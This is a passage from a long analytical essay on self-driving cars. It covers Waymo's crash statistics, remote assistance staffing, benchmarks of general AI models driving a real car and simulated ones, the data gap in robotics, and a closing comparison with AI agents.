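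0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21

The car would still have 79% fewer injury crashes than people. An analyst looking only at the total would almost certainly miss the problem.

Waymo's construction-zone and school-bus incidents show up even less in its injury figures, because they generally caused no injuries. A car that enters a closed lane adds to the count only if someone is hurt, and one serious injury would still leave the overall reduction at about 93%.

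An average also combines risks to different people. A pedestrian crossing an ordinary street in Phoenix may be much safer because of Waymo, while a construction worker on a freeway at night may face a new danger. California could therefore reasonably ban the cars from freeways and still let them carry passengers elsewhere. The overall figure supports letting Waymo operate in general, but the incidents show where its cars still need a driver.

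For the same reason, critics can't conclude from memorable videos of robotaxis doing foolish things that the cars crash more often than people do. On January 12 in Austin, five human drivers passed the same stopped school bus as the Waymo, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes. Human drivers' mistakes get less attention because they don't lead to recalls.

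### What remote helpers do

The Waymo in that incident was the first vehicle to stop correctly. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past based on that answer.

In remote assistance, people at a distance respond to a driverless car's requests for information or suggest what it should do. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its helpers don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. A helper joins when the car requests information, and the software can accept or reject the advice. A separate team in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of crashes. For example, after a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the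 car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. In rare cases, some of its US staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo told Congress that it had never used this tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, the company told investigators for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

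Remote helpers are too slow to prevent most crashes. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US offices and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and the helper's reaction time adds to that. At 35 mph, a car travels about 13 feet in 250 milliseconds. When a child runs into the road, the software has to brake by itself. The delay matters much less when a car has stopped and needs someone to interpret the scene.

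Senator Edward J. Markey's office also criticizes Waymo for employing half of its helpers overseas, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. Knowing the traffic law where the cars drive could matter, but the Austin mistake is weak evidence for this concern because the worker who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan. The mistake is better evidence against assurances from Zoox and Waymo that their software will reject dangerous advice. The software sends a question to a helper when it can't resolve a situation confidently, so it can't reliably catch a wrong answer.

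### How often do the cars need help?

The seven companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, all refused to disclose how often their cars get help. After its October 2023 crash, however, Cruise told CNBC that its cars received help every four to five miles and that it had about one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars had remote help for 2% to 4% of their driving time. At those rates, a helper responsible for 20 cars would be busy 40% to 80% of the time.

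Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Many of those cars would have been parked or charging, so this ratio overstates any improvement on Cruise. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At an average speed of 12.5 mph, about 1,900 of them would be on the road at any moment, or roughly 27 for each helper.

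The number of helpers also limits how much help the cars could have received. With 70 people on duty at all times, the helpers work a total of 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drive for about 320,000 hours. Even if every helper were always busy, the cars would have had help for at most 3.7% of their driving time, or less than two minutes per ride.

That ceiling is close to the top of Cruise's range, so staffing alone doesn't prove that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. If Waymo's helpers spent half their time on requests and each request took 30 seconds, they would handle about 700,000 a week, or one every six miles. If they spent only 5% of their time on requests, they would handle one every 57 miles. Only Waymo knows the true rate, which could be much lower still.

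Besides remote helpers, driverless cars need people to clean them, charge them, and collect the ones that get stuck. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car, far more than its number of remote helpers per car.

### Has the human gone, or only moved out of sight?

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes "a small army of human overseers" working behind the scenes. Senator Markey's office argues that if the cars need help often, the companies are exaggerating their autonomy, even if nobody steers them remotely. Koopman gives a similar reason for not yet counting Waymo's service as a success.

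Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, takes the opposite view, arguing that people should treat the partnership between humans and driverless cars as normal. Pilots have air traffic controllers, and taxi drivers phone their dispatchers, without anyone concluding that somebody else is doing their job. (Waymo itself rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because its helpers don't monitor a whole trip.)

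The numbers support a position between these two. Waymo's software does nearly all the driving, including the split-second decisions that prevent most crashes. One remote helper for every 27 moving cars is far less labor than a driver in each. But the helpers still do some of the work that makes edge cases hard, such as deciding what a strange scene means. The crash figures therefore measure the software and people together. Without the helpers, the cars might crash more often or just get stuck more often, and the published figures don't show which.

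The cars' dependence on people is easier to see when helpers can't respond in time. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact will often pull over or stop. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped at intersections with dead traffic lights and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop and had crossed thousands of these intersections that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a helper, and so many requests came in at once that responses were delayed.

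An average of one helper for every 43 cars therefore doesn't show whether a fleet has enough staff, because a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes. The company must either employ enough helpers to handle such an event or build cars that can handle it without them.

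## Can a general model drive a car?

A general model can steer a real car slowly around cones in an empty parking lot, but only one of the four that researchers tried in September 2026 finished the course. Driving in traffic is much harder. Driving is still a good test of whether general knowledge carries over, because engineers can compare models that know a great deal about the world with systems built only to drive.

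Developers can put a general model in control of a car without further training, train it on driving data first, or use its output to guide a specialized system that keeps control. Waymo takes the third approach.

### Putting an unmodified model in control

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four leading models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla. A model could request camera images, command the car to stop, or send a driving command that specified direction, steering, speed and duration. The car kept carrying out the last command while the model worked out the next one. The course was a 127-meter lane between cones, with three turns and a parking area at the end. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

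Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, and after each failure it had to write down what had gone wrong.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Typical delay before a driving order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49% of the course | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 seconds |
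| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 seconds |

Astra reached the parking area in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, at an average of about 1 mph. A person would need well under a minute. According to the leaderboard of Ramabadran and colleagues, the successful run cost $7.74 at list prices, which works out to more than $90 a mile.

Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, mostly because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Sol wrongly assumed that the cones' colors marked left and right. It identified this mistake in its written review and began the third attempt by stating that it would ignore the colors, but then ordered the car straight ahead twice and failed in the same place. Astra's review, by contrast, led it to keep to lower speeds on its second attempt and request images 33 times instead of 13.

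The test handicapped the models in ways that would not have affected a person at the wheel. The equipment limited how sharply the car could turn, and the instructions said that a right-angle turn at walking pace would take about 60 seconds, when it took about 25. Each model had only one conversation, so the ranking could change if the test were repeated. Still, Astra probably had little or no training specific to driving, and its success is good evidence that some general skill carries over to a very easy version of driving.

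In most earlier tests, models answered questions about recorded traffic scenes, which can overstate their ability to drive. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 vision-language models such questions, first with the photograph and then with a black image in its place. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, correctly chose how a road user was moving 59% of the time with the photograph and 59.5% without it. People scored 93%. GPT-4o could guess because the question included which camera had recorded the object and where it was in the image, and most traffic goes straight ahead. Other models did use the photograph. The largest version of Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 60% to 23.5% without it.

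*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 openly available models on 14,000 questions, and the best, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 54 out of 100. About three-quarters of its lead over the runner-up came from one task, marking where a described object is in the image. It scored 67 on that task, and the runner-up scored 1. A gap that large may partly reflect differences in how the models write coordinates.

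The question scores were also a poor guide to driving. Qwen3-VL (8B) and MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored almost the same on the questions, at 45.1 and 45.5, but when each controlled a simulated car, MiniCPM's driving score was six times Qwen's.

A good driving score can mislead, because a model can score well just by being timid. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) found that a program that always chose "slow", regardless of its surroundings, crashed in only 3% of simulated drives. A hand-written controller that knew every vehicle's position crashed in 37.5%, though it was a weak controller. One model, Qwen3.5, chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in one drive out of 12.

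The researchers therefore flipped the images, which showed the road from above, so that everything on the car's left appeared on its right. A model that was using the image should have swapped its "left" and "right" decisions. None of the six models tested this way did so more than about 13% of the time. These models were small enough to run on a single computer, so the result may not apply to the largest ones. Sol's trouble with the cones suggests that larger models can also confuse the two sides of a lane.

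### Training a general model to output a path

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, and developers then train it to drive. It takes in camera images, the car's recent speed and heading, and a route instruction such as "turn left in 50 meters". Its output is usually a list of points on the road ahead, called waypoints:

path = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

Each pair gives the position the car should reach at a set moment, such as a quarter of a second from now, then half a second. A simple controller compares the car's motion with the path many times a second and adjusts the steering, accelerator and brake.

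*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways a model can produce a path for the car. The model can write the path as text, or pass its internal numbers to a small added network that calculates the coordinates. It can also score a set of ready-made paths and pick the best, or start from a random path and refine it step by step.

All of this requires examples of driving. Developers usually take recordings of a skilled driver, show the model the camera footage, and adjust the model until its path is close to the driver's. Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA was an early example of a general model trained to drive directly from images and route instructions. Wayve tested another, LINGO-2, on public roads the same year.

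*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan et al., 2026) divides driving between two models. The first looks at the scene, describes the vehicles around the car, and writes a short instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously while moving slightly left to avoid a construction site. The second turns that instruction into waypoints. This division is meant to preserve the first model's general knowledge, which training on steering and speed can erode.

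Driving datasets rarely contain such detailed instructions, so the researchers had Gemini, Google's general model, write them. They gave it images with the car's later path drawn on top, along with the car's speed and direction over time. Gemini did labeling that might otherwise have taken people a very long time, but the driving itself came from an existing collection of expert driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator.

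SteerVLA beat the best earlier systems by 4.8 points on a standard CARLA test and by 8 points on the 11 kinds of situation the researchers classed as long-tail. That fits the idea that general knowledge helps most with unusual events. However, CARLA tests usually reuse the kinds of situation the systems trained on, so a "long-tail" situation may be rare on real roads but familiar to the model.

A model that can put common sense into words doesn't reliably use it to drive better. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that writes about the scene before it chooses a path. Writing improved the driving on 14.5% of test routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. Ling and colleagues then added a small network that decides, image by image, whether SimLingo should write. The success rate was 67% when the model always wrote,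 70% when it never did, and 76% when the added network decided.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 shows that such a model may still need more driving data even after its developer has trained it to drive. In the OpenLongTail experiment described earlier, ordinary driving clips improved its driving the most, probably by adapting it to a new set of cameras, which training on text would not have done.

### How do trained models handle situations they have never seen?

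*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a test designed to distinguish driving skill from memorization. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard situation, and the other has the same road and traffic but one unfamiliar change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales blocking the whole road. Developers are not allowed to train on the changed routes.

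Here are the success rates for some of the systems, including results that Ling and colleagues added later:

| System | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, a vision-language-action model | One camera | 79% | 55% |
| BLUE, built on SimLingo | One camera | 84% | 59% |
| BevAD, a learned system | Six cameras | 83% | 69% |
| BridgeDrive, a learned system | Camera and lidar | 95% | 75% |
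| PlanT 2.0, a learned planner | Exact positions of objects | 85% | 58% |
| PDMLite-F2D, a rule-based planner | Exact positions of objects | 97% | 95% |

On these routes, a learned planner's main weakness was deciding what to do about the objects around it. PlanT 2.0, which learned to drive from examples, had perfect information about those objects and still did no better than BLUE, which scored 59%. PDMLite-F2D also had perfect information and scored 95%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had written extra rules for it to handle these very situations, partly to prove that the routes were possible. Its lead over BLUE is therefore not good evidence that models fail because they can't see well enough.

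The individual failures suggest that the systems had learned patterns specific to the simulator. PlanT scored 100 at a standard construction site, but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. Another system, TransFuser++, scored 33 with the sign and 0 without it. All four systems the researchers examined closely fell from around 100 to 0 when a wall blocked the road, usually one with a picture of a road printed on it. One of the four had lidar, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

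SimLingo did especially badly when people were walking ahead of it in its lane, hitting them in 87% of cases. Its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

Some skills carried over. Most systems ignored harmless oddities, such as a crowd on the sidewalk, and usually slowed for something unfamiliar ahead. Two recognized long-legged animals, such as deer, more reliably than animals low to the ground, such as pigs.

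Starting from a vision-language model brought no clear advantage, which counts against the premise about carry-over. BevAD and BridgeDrive did better on the changed routes than SimLingo and BLUE. But SimLingo starts from a model with only about a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and leading general models are far larger. The test is fairly strong evidence against expecting common sense from a small model trained in one simulator, but much weaker evidence about a model like Astra.

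### Using a general model as an adviser

Waymo says vision-language models are good at high-level reasoning but are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. It therefore uses a two-part design it calls "thinking fast and slow". The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data and controls the car from moment to moment. The slow part is a vision-language model, trained with Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes and gives the driving system hints.

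Waymo's example is a police officer giving hand signals at a collision. The model can use the whole scene to infer what the officer wants, even if Waymo's driving data contains few scenes like it. The driving system then decides how the car should move. A separate safety system checks each proposed path against traffic laws and physical limits, and blocks any that risk a collision.

Waymo gives no figures for how much the hints help. Three months after publishing this example, it recalled its fleet over how the cars handle intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, so the hints had not solved that problem.

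Independent evidence supports giving models a narrow advisory role. After finding that models were poor at steering, de Curtò and colleagues tested whether they could at least recognize when the vehicle ahead was dangerously close. They showed two models each image and its mirror image, and counted a hazard if at least two of the four answers were yes. This was correct for 95.6% of 272 images that they had not used to choose the models or the voting rule. Accuracy improved when the system could leave tied votes to a conventional controller.

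In another experiment, a general model had more authority. Gemma 4, from Google, chose the maneuvers for a conventional planner that had the obstacles' locations. The planner reached its goal in 23 of 25 simulated drives on its own, but in only 8 with Gemma 4's instructions and 14 with random ones. Gemma 4 did worse than random because it instructed the planner to stop about four-fifths of the time. A model with broad knowledge can therefore make a good driving system worse if the system has to follow its instructions.

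### What stands in the way of direct control

Delay is the easiest limit to measure. At 35 mph, a car travels about 250 feet in the 4.9 seconds that Astra typically took to give an order. Smaller models are much faster. BLUE's change cut SimLingo's average time per image from 1.4 seconds to 0.55, which at the same speed cuts the distance traveled from about 72 feet to 28. A surprised human driver can take a second or more to brake, so half a second isn't hopeless, but it adds to the time the brakes need. Delay should also shrink as chips improve and developers train small models to imitate large ones. It is harder to determine how much of a large model's knowledge the small one keeps.

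Three-dimensional judgment may improve more slowly. In tests by de Curtò and colleagues, six models estimated the gap to the vehicle ahead from images that included a 10-meter ruler. Their average errors ranged from 6 to 54 meters. A simple program written for those images was off by 9 centimeters. A car with lidar can measure the gap directly, so a developer doesn't have to wait for general models to improve. But the model would then need training on lidar data, which is scarce on the internet, where general models get much of their knowledge.

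General models also lack data about actions. The internet has plenty of video filmed from moving cars, but very little of it records what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. In the cone test, models had to discover how the Corolla responded. Its steering took about 4 seconds to reach most of the requested angle from a standstill, but only about 2 when the car was already rolling. Claude Fable 5.1 first turned too far, then switched to gentler steering, and later failed at a bend because it turned too gently.

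A model could probably learn one car's controls from a modest amount of practice. Records of what happens after a bad decision in a rare situation are much harder to get, and companies use their fleets and simulators to produce them.

Even if a model drove superbly, its reliability would still be hard to prove. General knowledge may let a model learn from less driving, but showing that a car is no deadlier than human drivers would still take hundreds of millions of test miles. A new version can also behave very differently from an old one. Astra and Sol come from the same company, but one finished the course and the other never got past the first corner.

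An independent checking system like Waymo's can reduce the burden, since it can block a dangerous path whatever the reason for it. But it can only enforce rules that engineers know how to write down. They can fairly easily express "don't hit the truck" as a limit on speed and distance, but it is harder to write a rule for "do what the officer means", which requires the kind of judgment developers want from a general model.

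### How little driving data might be enough?

Wayve's driving model adapted to American roads with only 500 extra hours of local driving, which is some of the best evidence that a driving model can learn a new place from little local data. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in recorded data, where a model trained on four driving datasets performed well on four others.

These two results show that not every city needs its own Waymo-sized collection of data. But both models had already learned to drive from a lot of driving data, so the results show only that driving skill carries over from one place to another. That is a much smaller step than going from general knowledge to driving. Good average performance in a new city or dataset also doesn't show how the model would handle rare events, because most of the driving there is ordinary.

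*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) comes closer to removing the need for real driving data. It describes a system that was trained by trial and error in simulation, with guidance from a vision-language model, and then put in a full-size vehicle without any training on real roads. In three limited scenarios of 20 trials each, the system completed 18, 16 and 15 trials. A safety driver had to intervene in four trials of the last scenario.

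This is a counterexample to the claim that a car can't drive at all without recordings from a fleet. But the system still needed practice, which it got in a simulator. It also failed in 10% to 25% of trials, so it still had nearly all of the "march of nines" to complete.

### If teenagers can learn in tens of hours, why can't a model?

Human learners seem to show that driving doesn't require enormous amounts of data. A teenager like the one in Ed Olson's example can usually drive after less than 100 hours of practice, and will then handle many situations that never came up in a lesson.

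The usual reply is that the teenager has spent 16 years learning much of what driving requires, and the lessons only add the last part. By the first lesson, a teenager knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, can judge how fast a bicycle is approaching, and has crossed thousands of streets on foot.

Counting only a teenager's driving lessons is unfair, but experience alone may not explain the whole difference. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, hardly any of them spent driving. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving data, about five times as much. People may therefore also have better ways of learning from each hour, including any innate abilities. If today's models lack a comparable way of learning, more data of the same kind would be an inefficient substitute.

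Supporters of general models can argue that these models also have a lot of prior knowledge, having been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If the teenager learns quickly because of prior knowledge, a general model should also need only a little practice. The cone test gives this argument some support, since Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both improved a great deal after one or two failures.

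But a teenager has spent years moving through space and immediately feeling the results of each mistake, while a general model has mostly learned from what other people wrote, drew or filmed. This difference could explain why Sol described its error correctly and then repeated it. A model that could learn as flexibly as a person might also be too large to run on a car's computer.

A fairer experiment would give a general model the same 50 or so hours of practice as a teenage learner, in the same car, and then test both in situations that neither had met. If the model did as well as the learner, the result would show that a driving system can learn without a fleet's worth of data. But the people deciding whether to let the model drive alone would still have less evidence than they have for the teenager. New teenage drivers crash more often than experienced adults, but an examiner who passes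 one after a short drive relies on a century of evidence about how other people drove after similar lessons, and there is no such record for a new model.

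## Do robots and other machines face the same shortage of data?

Most robots start with far less data than driverless cars did. A car can record both what its driver sees and how the driver uses the wheel and pedals, and Tesla's cars produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving data every day. But when a person folds a shirt by hand, normally nothing records how they move or how hard they grip.

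A company that wants such a record usually has to pay for it. One way to make one is teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls a robot through every movement of a task. To train RT-2, the 2023 model that popularized vision-language-action models, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), people then spent 17 months teleoperating the robots through more than 130,000 short tasks.

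RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. It had learned who she was from internet data, and it had learned how to move the arm from robot data collected in kitchens. Developers can get internet data easily, but they are short of robot data.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset reported by then held about one year of robot data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

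The language half of the estimate is about right. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. Brian Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word.

The comparison with robots is weaker. An hour of text and an hour of arm movements contain different information, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours as a language model. In a UC Berkeley News interview carried in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said robots will probably need more hours, because physical work is more complex. But they might need fewer, since a robot model can start from a vision-language model, as RT-2 did. The 100,000-year estimate also holds only if nobody ever collects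 data faster. Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long, but he said in the same interview that humanoid robots wouldn't match the hype even within ten years.

He also doubts that simulation or online video can supply the missing data. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that simulators get wrong. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from a flat image.

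Companies have since collected much more data by recording people instead of robots. Generalist, a robotics company, trained its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, on more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of recordings from devices that people wore during ordinary activities. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours (about 114 years) of first-person video. Neither is robot data in Goldberg's sense, and his objection to video applies to Dyna's in particular. But GEN-1, whose initial training used no robot data, learned to control robots with about an hour of practice per task, so recordings of people can evidently replace a lot of teleoperation.

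Companies can also buy first-person recordings. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a plan by the robot maker Figure to spend $1 billion in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. At an assumed total cost of $20 an hour, that would buy 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years. The full 100,000 years would cost about $17.5 billion, which is less than Waymo raised from investors between 2020 and 2026. Money could therefore close Goldberg's gap if the recordings are good enough and one collection is useful for many kinds of work. An early result from Figure is a sixfold rise in chore success after one month, though this is hard to judge without the starting rate.

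Roboticists disagree about whether more data is the right goal. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes a debate that Goldberg moderated in May 2025. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Tedrake reported that as his team collected more demonstrations, robots began recovering from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program. Rus's laboratory puts sensors on volunteers while they cook, partly to capture rare events that nobody would think to program.

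On the other side, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, warned that without mathematical models of the task, engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Billard's objection gets weaker as companies buy more recordings, but Kaelbling's is about rare failures and would still hold if robots had as much data as chatbots.

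Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell for one job, then letting it collect data while it works. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years. That is far more than the one year in his estimate, presumably because it covers a single job. A general robot needs varied data as well as many hours of it.

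### What can general robot models do in 2026?

The strongest results come from the companies that built the models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that starts from a small vision-language model and learns from robots, videos of people and the internet. Generalist's GEN-1 starts from recordings of physical activity alone. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* covers its successor, released in August. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) tests an agent that is closer to an unmodified general model. The agent runs on Google's Gemini and controls a simulated kitchen robot.

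| Model | Task | Extra data for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Three repetitive jobs, such as folding boxes | About 1 hour on the robot | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, such as opening a jar | 5 minutes of demonstrations | 83% |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| π0.7 | Tasks in its training data | None | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or tasks new to that robot | None | 60% to 80% |
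| Gemini agent | 24 simulated kitchen tasks | None | 22% |

The tasks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. It does show that a robot can now learn a simple new skill from very little data, which supports the premise about carry-over. But the carry-over comes from a great deal of earlier physical training, and the Gemini agent did much worse.

In one of the best tests of whether skills carry over from one robot to another, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. It had learned folding on smaller, lighter robots, and its training data included no laundry tasks on the heavy arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who had also never folded shirts with those arms. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the bigger arms, instead of at an angle as in the training examples.

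Ai and colleagues also tried the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had never seen, giving it three to six instructions in a row. It followed them much more reliably than the company's earlier models did. It still failed at longer unfamiliar jobs unless someone helped. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken instructions so that it could give them instead, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person.

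The researchers acknowledge that these tests have a weakness, because their dataset is now so big that they can't be sure which tasks are really new. For example, they collected no data of robots loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appear in their videos of people.

Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, can control a whole humanoid robot. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates Google reported. The robot picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. With a more elaborate hand, it tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts and screwed in a light bulb in 36%. Goldberg said in September 2025 that no robot could change a light bulb, so progress is quick, but a 36% success rate is still too low for paid work.

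### Does performance grow with data?

Generalist reports that its models, like language models, improve predictably with more data and computing power. On the three jobs in the table, a model with no earlier training averaged 19%, GEN-0 (the previous model) averaged 64%, and GEN-1 averaged 99%. The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that earlier training helps. The increase to 99% is harder to interpret because Generalist also changed its methods for GEN-1 and let it learn by trial and error.

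Ai and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on what kind of data matters. They trained one version of π0.7 without a random fifth of its data and another without the fifth with the most varied tasks, so both versions had the same amount of data. The version without the varied data did much worse on new tasks. A developer who wants a robot to handle unfamiliar tasks should therefore collect data on new kinds of tasks before collecting more hours of the same ones.

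Poor data can help too. When the researchers added recordings of clumsy attempts at folding laundry, the model improved if each recording was labeled for speed and quality, but could get worse without those labels. Robot developers can therefore make use of failures, much as Waymo uses its cars' mistakes.

### How reliable would a robot working near people have to be?

A success rate of 99% is enough for some jobs. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so it would spoil about three boxes an hour if it worked nonstop, and a person could fix them. Ambi already sells machines that are roughly that reliable. Its robots have sorted over 100 million packages, or about 520 an hour if the 22 years of data are running time. Goldberg writes that they drop a package a few times an hour, which makes them about 99.4% reliable.

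Suppose a robot lifts patients out of bed in a nursing home 20 times a day. With a 99% success rate, it would fail once every five days. If the home will accept one failed lift in ten years, the robot may fail only once in about 73,000 lifts, a success rate of 99.9986%. Its failure rate would have to drop by a factor of about 730, which means adding nearly three "nines" to its reliability.

By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 219,000 lifts without a failure. A hundred robots could do that in under four months, whereas the same number of cars would need 12.5 years to show that they match the human death rate. The robots need less time because every lift gives a clear pass or fail. But developers could hardly run the early tests on patients, so they would use dummies, which don't faint, grab the bed rail or have drip lines that catch on the robot's arm.

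The box-folding robot can be safe without being skillful. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a companion model that detects when someone comes too close and stops the robot. A fence would also protect people by keeping them away from the robot. The lifting robot, however, has to touch the patient, and stopping halfway through a lift may be the most dangerous thing it could do.

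Improvisation could also become a hazard. Generalist is pleased that GEN-1 reaches for falling objects without specific training, but warns that such behavior can be a liability. A robot that lunges to save a falling cup in an empty packing station might hit someone if it did the same beside a patient.

### Is physical work easier or harder to automate than driving?

Much of robotics is easier than driving in the ways that made rare events such a problem for cars. Most robots move slowly and can stop when confused, which a car in the middle of a freeway can't safely do. A warehouse owner can also control the lighting, mark the floor and keep children out. Mistakes do less harm too, so a developer can let a robot crush a thousand boxes to learn from the failures, while a car company has to get nearly all its crashes from simulation.

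Contact makes handling objects harder than driving. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, and its software controls little more than steering and speed. The hand Google used for the light bulb has 22 separate movements to control, and the robot has to press the bulb into its socket firmly enough to catch the thread but not so firmly that the glass breaks. Simulators are weakest at modeling this kind of contact, so they help robot developers less than they help Waymo.

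Physical work also includes many different tasks, and skill at one may not carry over even to its opposite. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. The Gemini agent in *Robo-Harness K1* turned a simulated microwave off in five of ten attempts but never turned it on. A robot that moves from the sink to the stove may have to do a new task, whereas a driverless car does the same job in a new city.

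For now, customers fill these gaps with their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October in which customers upload recordings and adapt the company's model to each application. The company had reported in April, however, that π0.7 could do many tasks without such adaptation. Google typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt its smaller model to a new two-armed robot.

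At that price, a warehouse could afford new training data for every job. But an hour of box folding contains at most about 300 boxes, so a problem that affects one box in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in that hour. The robot will have to handle that box with whatever it learned elsewhere, or leave it for a person.

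## Are AI agents in the same position as self-driving cars?

An agent that writes software or answers email doesn't have to control hands or handle fragile objects, so it avoids much of what makes robots hard to build. In October 2025, Karpathy and Patel argued over whether it also avoids what delayed driverless cars. Karpathy used the cars to explain why he expected agents to take a decade, and Patel raised several objections.

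### Where Karpathy and Patel disagreed

Karpathy expects a wide gap between demo and product only in jobs where mistakes are too harmful, as they are in driving. He said many jobs aren't like that, but he thinks production software is like driving, because one careless change can open a security hole and expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded", whereas a car crash hurts the people near it.

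Patel said people make a driving mistake about every 400,000 miles or seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go that long without a mistake. (The two figures match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year.) But agents get through seven years of work much faster than people do. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each work five times as fast as a programmer who puts in 2,000 hours a year. Together they do seven years of work in under three hours. One serious error per seven years of work would be a superb rate for one employee, but at that rate the copies could make more than eight serious errors a day if they ran around the clock.

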